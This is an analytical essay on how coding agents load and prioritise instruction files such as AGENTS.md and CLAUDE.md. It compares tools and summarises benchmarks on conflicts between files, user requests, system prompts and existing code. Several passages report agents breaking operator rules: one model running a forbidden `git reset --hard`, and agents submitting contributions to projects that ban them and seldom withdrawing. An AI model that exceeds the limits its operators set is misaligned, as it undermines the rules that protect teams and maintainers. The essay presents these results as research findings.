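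According to the AGENTS.md website, the "closest AGENTS.md to the edited file wins" when files conflict, although an explicit request from the user overrides every file. Replacement can guarantee that the closest file wins. Suppose the warehouse project's root file calls for `print()` and the file in its `payments` folder calls for `logging`. Under replacement, an agent editing the payments code never receives the line about `print()`, so it can't follow it. Under concatenation, the agent receives both lines, and the closest file wins only if the model gives that file more weight, which it may do in most sessions but not in others.

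The website's wording fits either design. According to the website, agents read the nearest file in the directory tree, which suggests that this file replaces the others. But the website also states that the closest file takes precedence, which could mean that agents read every file and prefer the closest one when two disagree.

However, replacement drops the whole overridden file, not just the conflicting lines. If the root file also forbids edits to the database migrations, an agent in `payments` works without that rule unless someone has copied it into the nested file, where the copy can also go stale.

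Nous Research's Hermes agent uses replacement, but it chooses by filename instead of distance. At startup, it looks in the working folder for `.hermes.md`, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and `.cursorrules`, in that order, and loads only the first one it finds. If a team maintains CLAUDE.md and has forgotten about an old AGENTS.md, Hermes will load the old file instead of the maintained one every time.

Ideally, a harness would combine the instruction files and remove only the lines that are overruled. Claude Code does something similar for its settings, which consist of names and values. If two settings files give the same name different values, the harness can detect the conflict and apply a fixed order of priority. Anthropic ranks managed settings, which an organisation controls, first, followed by local, project and then user settings.

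Instruction files are prose, so this method doesn't work for them. "Indent with tabs" and "Use four spaces per level" share no name, and a program would have to interpret both sentences to detect the conflict. Anthropic recommends permissions or hooks for cases "where you need a guarantee instead of guidance". In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) similarly calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control.

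### What the main tools load

Most of the main tools concatenate instruction files, but the tools' makers disagree about which file should take precedence when two conflict. Xu and Wu point out that Claude Code's documentation covers conflicts between two instruction files but not conflicts between a file and the code.

Claude Code loads the organisation's managed file first, then the user-level file, then the project files from the top folder down. Each folder's `CLAUDE.local.md` comes directly after its `CLAUDE.md`. It joins these files without removing anything, and Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

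In an earlier version of the same page, Anthropic stated that more specific locations take precedence over broader ones. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed that sentence, and the page described the order in which the files load. One passage still gave project rules higher priority than user-level rules, but only because project rules load later.

Users can exclude other CLAUDE.md files with the `claudeMdExcludes` setting, but not the managed one, so an organisation can be sure that its text reaches the model. That doesn't guarantee that the model will prefer this text to a contradictory line in a project file. If later text carries more weight, the managed file has the worst position, because it loads first.

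Codex CLI combines the two designs. Within a folder, a file named `AGENTS.override.md` replaces the AGENTS.md beside it. If someone adds a temporary override and forgets to delete it, later corrections to AGENTS.md won't reach the agent. Across folders, Codex joins the files with blank lines. According to OpenAI, files closer to the current folder override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". The harness leaves the earlier text in place, so this override depends on the model following the later instructions.

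Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default (about 32,000 characters of English text). It starts with the broadest file, so a long root file can leave no room for the nested file meant to override it.

OpenCode, another coding agent, combines the files and "does not resolve conflicts between them", according to OpenCode's *Instructions*. It loads the user-level file first, then the file in the starting folder, then those in the folders above, so the root file comes last. Codex reads the same project files in the opposite order. If models favour later text, they are more likely to follow a nested rule in Codex and a root rule in OpenCode.

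GitHub's rules for Copilot CLI differ from its rules for Copilot on the GitHub website. The CLI combines user-level and repository files and removes exact duplicates, but GitHub defines no general order of precedence and advises against conflicting instructions. The CLI also reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, so a team that keeps a separate file for each agent gives Copilot all of them, including any the team no longer updates. On the website, GitHub ranks personal instructions first, then the repository's, then the organisation's, but Copilot still receives every relevant set.

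Cursor's *Rules* almost reverses that order. In this code editor, team rules take precedence over project rules, which take precedence over user rules. A company standard should therefore override a conflicting personal preference in Cursor but yield to it on GitHub, although the model sees both texts in either product. For AGENTS.md files, Cursor instead gives precedence to the more specific instructions. A developer can't replace a Cursor rule by creating another with the same filename in a different folder, because Cursor identifies rules by their full path and applies both.

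GitLab's *AGENTS.md customization files* and Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* describe concatenating instruction files but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. GitLab Duo, GitLab's assistant, reads a subfolder's instruction file before editing anything there. Google's Gemini CLI looks for an instruction file whenever a tool opens a file or folder.

| Tool | What reaches the model | Stated rule for conflicts |
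|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | All files, broadest first, and subfolder files once the agent works there | None, and Claude may pick arbitrarily |
| Codex CLI | At most one file per folder, broadest first, up to the size limit | Later text overrides earlier text |
| OpenCode | User-level file, then from the starting folder upwards, and subfolder files once the agent reads there | None |
| GitLab Duo | User-level and workspace files, and subfolder files before edits there | None |
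| Copilot CLI | User-level and repository files under several filenames | No general order |
| Copilot on GitHub | Personal, repository and organisation instructions | Personal, then repository, then organisation; nearest AGENTS.md first |
| Cursor | Team, project and user rules, and AGENTS.md files | Team, then project, then user; most specific AGENTS.md first |
| Gemini CLI | User-level and workspace files, and others as tools open folders | None |
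| Hermes | The first of four filenames it finds | The other files don't load |

Only Hermes and the override files in Codex settle a conflict before the text reaches the model.

### Tabs, spaces and two test runners

Suppose the warehouse project has the following instructions, and the user asks for a fix in `payments/refunds.py`.

- The user-level file contains "Indent with tabs".
- The root file contains "Indent with four spaces" and "Run the tests with pytest".
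- The file in `payments` contains "Run the tests with unittest" and nothing about indentation.

Both pytest and unittest run Python tests. Each agent finds the same three texts under the filenames it recognises. The table lists what the model receives, in order, for each folder where the user might start the agent.

| Tool | Started at the root | Started in `payments` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Tabs, four spaces, pytest, then unittest once the agent reads a file in `payments` | Tabs, four spaces, pytest, unittest |
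| Codex CLI | Tabs, four spaces, pytest | Tabs, four spaces, pytest, unittest |
| OpenCode | Tabs, four spaces, pytest, then unittest once the agent reads a file in `payments` | Tabs, unittest, four spaces, pytest |

The model always receives both indentation rules, with tabs first. A model that prioritises later or more specific text will choose spaces. But a model could reasonably choose tabs, because the user-level file records this user's preference.

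The choice of test runner varies more. When the user starts Codex CLI at the root, the unittest line never reaches the model, so the agent sees no conflict and will probably run pytest. If pytest doesn't find all the payments tests, part of the fix goes unchecked. In OpenCode, the order of the two lines depends on the starting folder. An agent that prefers the line it read last would use unittest if it started at the root and pytest if it started in `payments`.

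A harness that loaded only the closest file would give the model a single line, "Run the tests with unittest". This would settle the conflict over test runners in favour of the nested file, but it would also remove both indentation rules, so the agent would have to infer the indentation from the existing code. Whoever wrote the nested file probably meant to leave the indentation rule alone, and it would have stayed in place if the harness had concatenated the files.

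### Which file the model prefers

No published experiment appears to test which file agents follow when a user-level file contradicts a project-level file, or when a nested file contradicts a root file. Documentation from OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor gives an order of precedence but doesn't report how often their agents follow it.

The nearest evidence is *Harness-IF*, in which Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) studied whether a rule's position in an agent's context matters. They distinguish the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and the user's request. In a pilot with nine model builds, they created four conflicts between rules in different positions, and counterbalanced them so that a rule's content would not decide the result. Across all the models, system prompts, project files and user requests prevailed over tool and skill descriptions.

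This ranking did not follow the position of the texts in the prompt, which is evidence against a rule that later text wins. However, Huang and colleagues treat CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and CONTRIBUTING.md as one kind of source, so the pilot doesn't test conflicts between such files. Position might matter more between a user-level and a project-level file, which reach the model in the same message.

Xu and Wu's precedence sentence also prevailed from an earlier position, but it didn't prescribe a competing convention, as a line about tabs would.

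A model's habits make such conflicts harder to interpret. In their main benchmark, Huang and colleagues gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. Compliance averaged 5.8 percentage points lower on rules that go against what models do unprompted, which the researchers identified partly by running tasks with the rule withheld. Another model judged most of the results, so the exact percentages depend on its reliability, but all 12 models did worse on these rules.

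When two files disagree, one of them often matches the model's default behavior. Python programmers usually indent with four spaces, so an agent that does so in the warehouse project may be following the root file or ignoring both files. The user might conclude that project files override user-level files, then find that the agent still uses spaces in a project whose root file calls for tabs.

A proper test would therefore have to swap the two rules between the files, as Xu and Wu swapped conventions between the file and the code. It would also have to vary the files' order independently of their location. In Codex CLI, for example, the more deeply nested file always comes later, so a preference for nested files would look the same as a preference for later text.

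### When the file changes during a session

An agent can also have an outdated copy of a file that is correct on disk. Suppose a user, halfway through a session, uses a text editor to correct a line in CLAUDE.md that still calls for `print()`. The agent's context still contains the old line, and the agent will keep using it until the harness supplies the new one.

In OpenCode, the delay depends on where the file is. If someone edits the user-level file, or a file in or above the starting folder, OpenCode detects the change before its next request to the model and inserts an update. It doesn't detect edits to a nested file it has already loaded. Reading the same folder again doesn't normally help, because OpenCode skips nested files whose text is already in the session history. OpenCode advises users to start a new session if the change has to apply immediately.

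OpenCode can also load the corrected text later without the user asking. When it compacts a long conversation, the old instruction may disappear from the history, and the next read in that folder can load the current version. The agent would then follow the new rule, but code it wrote before the compaction would still follow the old one.

Other tools update at different times:

- Codex CLI needs a restart, which OpenAI recommends if the instructions look stale.
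- Copilot CLI applies changes only after the user exits, but the user can then resume the same session.
- GitLab Duo applies them only in new conversations.
- Gemini CLI has a command, `/memory reload`, that makes it scan for the files again.
- Claude Code restores the root file after `/compact`, but nested files don't return until the agent next reads something in their folder, so it may work for a while without them.

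Sending the model an update doesn't necessarily remove the old text from its context. If someone deletes all the AGENTS.md files that OpenCode loaded at the start, OpenCode tells the model that the earlier instructions no longer apply, which would be unnecessary if they had disappeared from the context. A corrected line may likewise appear in the same conversation as the line it corrects, and the agent then has to work out from the update which one is current.

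On GitHub, the instructions an agent reads can also depend on the branch, a parallel version of the code. When Copilot reviews a pull request, it uses the instructions from the branch that will receive the changes. If a developer converts the warehouse modules to `logging` and corrects the instruction file in the same pull request, Copilot will review the new code with the old `print()` rule in its context and may object to the conversion.

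### Contradictions within one file

Even a single instruction file can contain conflicting instructions. dos Santos and colleagues list this fault in their catalogue as Conflicting Instructions. They gave each of their 100 files to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with a description of the fault and examples of real and apparent contradictions. The model flagged 28 files, and one of the researchers read the flagged passages and confirmed 16 of the files.

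One confirmed contradiction is in the inkline project's instruction file. The "Component Guidelines" section places components in `packages/ui/components`, but a later section on how to create a component starts with a new folder in `packages/components`. An agent adding a component can't follow both. Perhaps the developers moved the folder and updated only one of the lines, leaving the other stale. The correct path isn't clear from the file alone, but checking which folders exist might settle it.

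The model was right about 57% of the files it flagged for contradictions, compared with over 80% for each of the other three faults it searched for. One reason may be that an exception to a rule can look like a contradiction. In OpenAI's documentation for Codex, a sample user-level file contains the rule "Always run `npm test` after modifying JavaScript files", and a sample file for a payments service contains "Use `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`". The payments rule names the command it replaces and applies only to one folder. Without the words "instead of `npm test`", a reader couldn't tell whether the payments team wanted both commands or only its own.

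It is also possible to miss a real contradiction, because the conflicting rules may share no words. "Keep functions under 20 lines" and "Don't restructure existing code" are compatible until an agent has to add a line to a function that already has 19. Finding such a conflict requires imagining a task in which both rules apply.

Longer files also have more pairs of instructions to check for contradictions. A file with n instructions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the median file in Chakrabarti's study, with 39 instructions, has 741 pairs, and a file with 200 instructions has 19,900. In the sample that dos Santos and colleagues examined, 81% of the files with a confirmed contradiction were at least 200 lines long, compared with 42% of all files.

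The 16 confirmed cases are probably an undercount. The researcher checked only the files that the model had flagged, so any contradictions the model missed weren't counted. The sample also contained only one root file per project, which excludes conflicts with nested files. Surveys of public repositories also can't count conflicts between a project's file and its developers' user-level files, because the user-level files stay on each developer's machine.

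## When the task request contradicts the file

In the warehouse project, CLAUDE.md still contains an instruction to use `print()`, but a user may ask for the new low-stock warning to use `logging`. Claude Code and Codex CLI put both the file and the request in user messages, so the model can't tell from the message type which one to follow.

### Explicit clash, implied clash and silence

Suppose CLAUDE.md also contains the rule "Never edit the database schema". The schema defines a database's tables and the columns in each. Whether the rule conflicts with a request depends on what the user asks for.

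| Case | Request | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit clash | "Add an `expiry_date` column to the stock table" | The request asks for what the rule forbids |
| Implied clash | "Save each delivery's expiry date in the database" | The request doesn't mention the schema, but no existing column can hold the date |
| Silence | "Fix the rounding error in refunds" | The agent can do the whole task without touching the schema |

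A user may not know that their request contradicts the instruction file, even when the clash is explicit to anyone who reads both. A user who writes "ignore the schema rule this time" clearly knows about the rule, but one who only asks for the column may never have opened CLAUDE.md.

An implied clash appears only once the agent has looked at the code. The agent has to read the schema to learn that no column can hold the date, and by then it may have written half of the feature. It also may not be able to tell whether the clash is real, since it might find another place for the date that the user would accept.

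When the request doesn't mention a rule in the file, the two don't conflict, and the agent should follow the rule. If the file restricts schema changes, a user who asks for a refund fix hasn't given permission to make one. Teams write instruction files so that nobody has to repeat every rule in every request.

A stale rule also stays in force when the request doesn't mention what the rule covers. Xu and Wu's feature requests described only what the program should do, so they didn't contradict the outdated file. If the user asks for `logging` and the agent complies, the request overrides the stale line only for that session.

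### Why the request is supposed to win

The AGENTS.md website states that explicit user prompts override the files. One argument for this rule is that the request is newer. Whoever wrote the file didn't know about today's task, and the user may know what has changed since. The request is also usually more specific, because it concerns one change while the file covers the whole project.

These two arguments can conflict. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete every script that no other code imports, and the file contains the line "Keep `export_stock.py`, the accountants run it by hand". The request is newer, but the rule is more specific. Lawyers faced with the same problem in statutes have a traditional maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. The website's norm covers only explicit prompts, and the user never mentioned the script, so on a strict reading it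 should stay.

A stronger objection is that a rule may protect people other than the user. For example, another team's reporting software might read the warehouse database directly, and a schema change would break its reports. A project-level file can record a whole team's decision, while the request for the new column comes from one person, who may have joined after the rule was written. Reading the rule may not alert that person to the problem, since most directives in such files give no reason.

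Many rules concern work with other people. In Zarzycki's census, 85.4% of repositories with instruction files had rules about workflow. Of the files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 27.2% required a test plan, based on a small model's labels. The reviewer needs that plan more than the person who asked for the change does.

### Explicit clashes in OctoBench-Conflict

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents resolve explicit conflicts between instructions. Its main benchmark has 217 coding tasks without contradictions. A separate set, OctoBench-Conflict, has 32 tasks, each with exactly one pair of contradictory instructions. The two instructions come from different sources, which can be the system prompt, the user's request, or the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.

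A language model read the record of each run and judged which instruction the agent had followed. The researchers didn't decide in advance which source should take precedence. The table shows results for eight models from late 2025.

| Model | Request against file: followed the request | System prompt against file: followed the system prompt | Request against system prompt: followed the request |
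|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 95.7% | 83.3% | 64.0% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 90.5% | 61.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 86.4% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6% | 66.7% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.8% | 94.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 88.2% | 44.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 63.0% |

Every model followed both the request and the system prompt more often than the file. When those two conflicted, four models favored the request and four favored the system prompt.

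The percentages probably come from very few runs. Ding and colleagues don't state the number, but 95.7% and 82.6% match 22 and 19 out of 23, and most of the figures for conflicts between the system prompt and the file match a whole number out of 18. If so, a single run changes a result by four to six percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The direction the eight models share is less likely to be due to chance, although they all faced the same few conflicts. The models are also older than those Xu and Wu tested, and the results depend on another model's judgment.

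The content of the instructions strongly affected how agents resolved conflicts between the request and the system prompt, the only kind of conflict that Ding and colleagues break down by content. In one, the system prompt banned emoji and the user asked for lots of them. In another, the system prompt forbade the command `git reset --hard`, which can permanently discard work, and the user asked the agent to run it to undo three commits.

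MiniMax-M2.1 used emoji every time but never ran the forbidden command. ChatGLM-4.6 never used emoji but ran the command every time, sometimes after checking the repository's status and suggesting a backup. Six of the eight models never ran the command. A model that averages around 50% can therefore always follow the user in some conflicts and never in others. The figures for requests that contradict the file may hide similar differences, so they don't predict whether an agent will follow a rule such as "Never edit the database schema".

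### A tie between the file and the request

The precedence pilot by Huang and colleagues controls better for the content of the rules, because it swapped the two rules in each conflict in half of the runs. OctoBench-Conflict doesn't do this, so the models it tested may sometimes have followed the request because they already tended to do what it asked.

The pilot comprised 916 runs, and a program rather than a model scored them. Of these, 889 had a clear winner.

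The project file, the user's request and the system prompt tied at an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions were last at 4.56.

Huang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each source i a strength βᵢ, and the chance that source i prevails over source j is

P(i over j) = e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ))

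The fitted strengths are 0.65 for the project file, 0.60 for the request and −1.29 for skill descriptions. Under the formula, the project file would prevail over the request 51% of the time and over a skill description 87% of the time. The pilot therefore shows a clear difference in strength between project files and skill descriptions, but not between project files and user requests.

The tie doesn't refute OctoBench-Conflict. The pilot pools nine older model builds, only six of which individually reproduced its overall ranking. Its four conflicts were all about style, where neither choice matters much. The OctoBench-Conflict requests may also have been more insistent. In the emoji conflict, for example, the user claims to be unable to understand text without emojis. Together, the two experiments suggest that the request has an advantage when it explicitly contradicts the file, but they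 don't show how large the advantage is or whether it holds for every kind of rule.

### Rules that run against a model's habits

A model's habits can also affect how it handles this kind of conflict. In Huang and colleagues' main benchmark, the gap between overall compliance and compliance with rules that go against the model's habits ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points across the 12 models.

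A behavior counted as a habit if at least five of nine model builds showed it in runs without the rule. For example, agents tend to write explanatory documents, and two of them created an extra documentation file even though a rule explicitly prohibited it.

Researchers assigned many of the labels by judgment rather than from such runs, and the origin of others is unknown. GPT-5.2 was also involved in about 87% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. But the gap doesn't depend on the judge, since it also appeared for every model among the verdicts that came from a program alone, where it was larger, averaging 13.1 points.

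The main benchmark didn't set project files against user instructions, so its results measure how often models follow a rule, not which source they prefer. Models complied with 79.1% of the rules in project files and 54.5% of those in user instructions, but every scored rule in the user instructions went against the models' habits, while only some of those in the project files did.

An average gap of about six points is small compared with the results of OctoBench-Conflict, where every model followed the request at least twice as often as it followed the file. But Huang and colleagues measured the gap with rules that no other instruction contradicted. When two instructions conflict, the model has to break one of them, and a habit may then have more influence.

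### A request that the project forbids

A request can implicitly conflict with a project's rules, such as when a user asks an agent to contribute a bug fix to an open-source project that bans AI contributions. Submitting any fix would break the ban, which protects maintainers from having to review large numbers of generated changes.

In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents follow projects' rules about AI assistance, including bans on AI contributions. They collected 106 issues from 49 repositories and asked four agents to resolve them, commit the changes and write a pull request description. Where a project banned AI contributions, they counted an agent as complying only if it declined to contribute and gave the ban as its reason.

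No agent refused unaided in about 30 runs each. When the researchers then quoted the ban word for word in AGENTS.md, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs, and the other three agents still never refused. An agent with zero refusals in 30 runs could still have a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%.

Other projects accept AI contributions but require contributors to disclose them. An agent can follow that rule and still do everything the user asked. The table compares the two rules in the same experiment.

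| Agent | Refused, unaided | Refused, ban quoted in AGENTS.md | Disclosed, unaided | Disclosed, rule quoted in AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 0% | 0% | 23% | 20% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | 0% | 0% | 17% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 0% | 10% | 40% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 37% | 77% |

A line in AGENTS.md greatly increased disclosure in three of the four agents, so those agents respond to the file. The same kind of line had almost no effect when obeying it meant abandoning the request, as one would expect if the request outranks the file.

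After an agent had broken the ban, the researchers also sent it a message that quoted the rule and asked it to withdraw its contribution. This message was newer and more specific than the original request, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in only 7 of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 in none. If agents just followed the latest explicit instruction, most of them should have withdrawn. Yang and colleagues may have measured agents' general reluctance to give up on a task as well as a preference for requests over files.

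### When the request doesn't mention the rule

Most everyday requests don't mention most of a project's rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents follow the rules in that situation. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects and 823 mandatory rules, most of them from the projects' contributor documentation. For instance, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, and Django requires that line to be in the past tense.

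Each rule has a small program that first checks whether the rule applies to what the agent did. The program for Django's commit-message rule skips the rule if the agent made no commits. Otherwise, it checks whether the message's first line starts with a past-tense verb and ends with a period. The compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, excluding those the program couldn't decide. Two engineers reviewed 150 of the programs, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of the whole set are sound.

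The prompt told agents to read and follow the project's guidelines before starting, but it didn't repeat the individual rules. Depending on the condition, agents received either only a link to the guidelines or a local file that listed the rules.

Four models in two harnesses attempted every task. With only the link, they followed an average of 55.7% of applicable rules in one harness and 58.2% in the other. With the local file, they followed 64.4% and 67.0%. The share of issues they fixed barely changed.

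Much of the failure in the first condition came from agents not reading the rules. They tried to fetch the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the rules in 12.6%. The local file is a closer substitute for CLAUDE.md, although agents still had to open it, and did so in 91.6% of runs. They still broke about a third of the applicable rules, so having the text available doesn't ensure that agents follow it.

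The benefit of the local file depended on the kind of rule. These are the averages for OpenHands, one of the two harnesses.

| Kind of rule | Link only | Local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Dang and colleagues found that agents kept most of the style rules even when they hadn't read them, probably because those rules match how models already write Python. Reading the rules helps a lot more with commit messages, where projects differ more. Django requires an issue number in the commit message and Flask prohibits one, so an agent can't satisfy both by habit. These results are further evidence that a high compliance rate doesn't always mean agents are following the text.

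Agents did better in OctoBench's main set, which also contains no contradictions. The eight models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks on average, but they passed every check in at most 28.1% of tasks. Each task has about 33 checks, so an agent can follow most of the rules and still break several.

These averages are lower than the 90% of choices that matched the stale file in Xu and Wu's projects. There, the feature required four or five choices that the file directly addressed. In SWE-CC, about 23 rules applied in a typical run, and many were about commits and pull requests rather than code. An agent may be more likely to overlook a rule about how to submit its work than one about the line it is writing. Stale rules about submitting work might therefore have less effect than stale coding conventions, but no one has tested this.

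### Request over file over code

The experiments suggest that agents tend to follow the request over the file and the file over the code, though the evidence is stronger for one comparison than for the other.

| Comparison | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| File over code | Two groups of researchers swapped the conventions and got nearly the same result | Strong for coding conventions |
| Request over file | All eight models in OctoBench-Conflict leaned this way, but the counterbalanced pilot found a tie | Moderate for explicit clashes |
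| Request over code | Follows from the other two comparisons | Inferred |
| System prompt over file | The same two sources as for request over file | Moderate |
| Request against system prompt | The result varied with the model and the content | No general order |

Agents' best-established preference is for the instruction file over the code, but Xu and Wu reversed this default by adding one sentence.

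Agents' preference for the request over the file is less certain, and it seems to apply mainly to instructions rather than information. In aghub, Claude Sonnet 5.5 often searched the stale folder named in CLAUDE.md even when the bug report named the right module. The report didn't tell the agent to disregard the file.

None of these experiments put all three sources in one task. Combining their results assumes that a model that follows the request over the file, and the file over the code, will also follow the request over the code. That seems likely, but the comparisons come from different models and different kinds of rule. In a direct test, the request, the file and the existing code would each use a different, incompatible convention, such as signalling an error with an exception, an error code or an empty value. The test would cover all six ways of assigning the conventions to the sources.

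If the ordering holds, a stale line has the most influence when the user doesn't mention its subject, for example because the user assumes the agent will copy the existing modules.

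## Which source an agent should trust

Coding agents usually follow the instruction file when existing code contradicts it. Whether they should depends on which one is wrong, and the agent often can't tell from the text in front of it. It needs a policy that works across different kinds of conflict. It could follow the file, the code, or whichever is newer or better supported, or it could stop and ask the user.

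### Four hard cases

The cases below come from the warehouse project. An interface here is the set of functions one part of a program calls to use another, and an API key is a password one program uses to log in to another.

| Case | Instruction file | Existing code | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "Store prices as floating-point numbers" | The team has since converted every module to whole cents | Use whole cents |
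| Migration | "Use the new stock interface" | Most modules still use the old interface | Use the new interface in new code |
| Secrets | "Never write passwords or API keys to the log" | Several modules log whole requests, including the keys | Keep the keys out of the log |
| Test command | "Run `pytest tests/stock`" | The team has moved the tests to another folder | Run the tests in their new folder |

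The last column relies on facts the agent may not have, such as whether the team still intends to finish the migration.

Conflicts like the migration case are common in real projects. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 184 rules about what each part of a project may import, taken from the instruction files of 115 open-source projects. Human reviewers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day the rule was written. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic checker missed violations in 5 of 40 rules it passed. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file.

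One of these rules prohibited importing MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 MUI imports when the rule was new and 74 when the researchers took their snapshot. Another project prohibited `encoding/json` in its business code, but that code imported it in 107 places at both times. An agent that followed the most common practice in the existing code would have used the prohibited library in both projects.

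### Follow the file

1. When several ways of writing new code would work, the right one is the one the maintainers want.
2. The instruction file records what they want, while the code only shows what somebody did.
3. The agent rarely has better evidence of their wishes.
4. So the agent should follow the file.

Zhu and colleagues support the second premise by pointing out that code rarely shows why developers wrote it as they did. A long chain of `if` and `else` may reflect an old requirement or just one developer's taste. Teams also have most reason to write a rule down when the code doesn't already show it, so a conflict alone isn't a sign that the file is stale.

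But the file records what the maintainers wanted when they wrote it. In cog, they edited the file 13 times after the interface moved without changing the stale line, so a line's presence is only weak evidence that anyone still wants it.

One advantage of following the file is that it makes agents predictable. If the team changes its mind, it can edit one line and every agent will follow the new convention, whereas an agent that copies the code will keep using the old one until someone has converted the modules. This helps only if the team notices that the line is outdated.

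### Follow the code

1. New code has to work with the code that is already there.
2. The existing code runs and the tests check it, while nothing checks the instruction file.
3. A source that has passed a check is more likely to be right than one that hasn't.
4. So the agent should follow the code.

*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) reports that some users expect an agent to put the conventions of the surrounding code above global ones when the two differ. But users also frequently told agents to follow official style guides.

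The third premise is the weak point. Tests check what a program does, but a module can pass all of them and still write API keys to the log or use a library the team is trying to remove. Teams often need written rules for things their tests don't cover.

Consistency has value even when the convention is poor, because a team can convert uniform code more easily than a mixture. This is the best argument for matching existing code, and it is persuasive for naming and layout. In a migration, though, every new use of the old interface adds to the remaining work. Similarly, once a key has been logged, converting the code later won't remove the key from existing copies of the log.

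### Follow whichever is newer or better supported

1. A stale line and an unfinished migration both arise when a change reaches one source before the other.
2. Version history shows which source changed last.
3. A later decision normally replaces an earlier one.
4. So the agent should follow the newer source or, if the dates don't settle the matter, the one with more evidence behind it.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, summarizes a similar ordering for instructions of equal authority, in which explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. Because explicitness comes first, that ordering would favor a written line over a convention the agent infers from code, regardless of their dates. The policy here gives dates more weight.

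Dates can mislead, however. The maintainers of aghub edited CLAUDE.md four times after they moved the folder, so the file looks newer than the move even though the relevant line is older. The agent would have to check when that line was last changed. A recent module may also be a copy of an old one and not reflect a recent decision.

Counting examples has the same problem, since 107 imports may all go back to one choice that developers kept copying. Agents also don't reliably judge how well the examples support a convention. Zhu and colleagues found that moving an example to a different file, without changing the number of examples, could shift the share of runs that adopted its convention from 0% to 100%.

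An agent could instead look at whether the number of imports is changing. The drop from 132 to 74 MUI imports suggests that the team is removing the library. The number of `encoding/json` imports stayed at 107, which is harder to interpret because the team could have either postponed the migration or given up on it.

### Stop and ask

1. Sometimes nothing in the repository shows whether the team still wants what the file prescribes.
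2. The user knows, or can ask someone who does.
3. A question costs less than code based on a wrong guess.
4. So the agent should ask before it writes the code.

An agent that asks the user about every conflict could ask too often. Each feature in Xu and Wu's projects involved four or five conflicts, and a user who gets that many questions may soon approve the answers without thinking. The user may also be new to the project and know no more than the agent.

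The policy is more practical if the agent asks only when the answer matters and it can't find out for itself. Let p be the chance that it chooses wrongly after checking the repository, L the cost of a wrong choice, and q the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when

p · L > q

For the missing test folder, p is close to zero once the agent has searched. Agents that used a stale path typically recovered within two calls. For the migration, p may still be high after every available check, so asking is worth the interruption.

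### The policies on the hard cases

| Policy | Money | Migration | Secrets | Test command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the file | Wrong | Right | Right | Fails, because the folder is gone |
| Follow the code | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Follow the newer source | Right | Right if the line is newer than the old code | Wrong if the leak is newer than the rule | Right |
| Follow the better-supported source, by number of examples | Right | Wrong | Wrong if most modules log the keys | Right |
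| Stop and ask | Right | Right | Right, but the rule already gives the answer | Right, but slower than a search |

A rule to always trust the code over the instruction file therefore works in the money and test command cases but fails in the migration and secrets cases. Xu and Wu recommend a sentence that gives the code precedence, and it made agents follow the code in about nine out of ten choices. However, the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 of their projects.

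No published experiment appears to give agents an instruction to prefer the code in a project where the file is right. In some of the STYLE.md trials, the document was right and the code was wrong, but the agents weren't told to prefer the code. Researchers could test this by adding the precedence sentence to projects where the code breaks a sound rule. Agents obeyed the sentence so consistently before that they would probably copy the faulty code in many of their choices.

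The wording might limit the damage. The sentence covers "conventions used in the existing code", and an agent may not regard one careless log call as a convention, though it may well regard logging whole requests as one if every module does it. The sentence also makes the agent report the inconsistency, but the user reads the report only after the agent has written the code and perhaps run it.

*ContextCov* (2026) reports that agents often break documented standards by imitating nearby code. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which agents nearly always followed the file. But if agents do have this habit in larger projects, a rule to trust the code first would strengthen it.

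### Obey rules and check descriptions

Xu and Wu also propose that model makers train agents to follow rules and to check descriptions against the code, rather than to rank the sources as a whole. They haven't tested the proposal.

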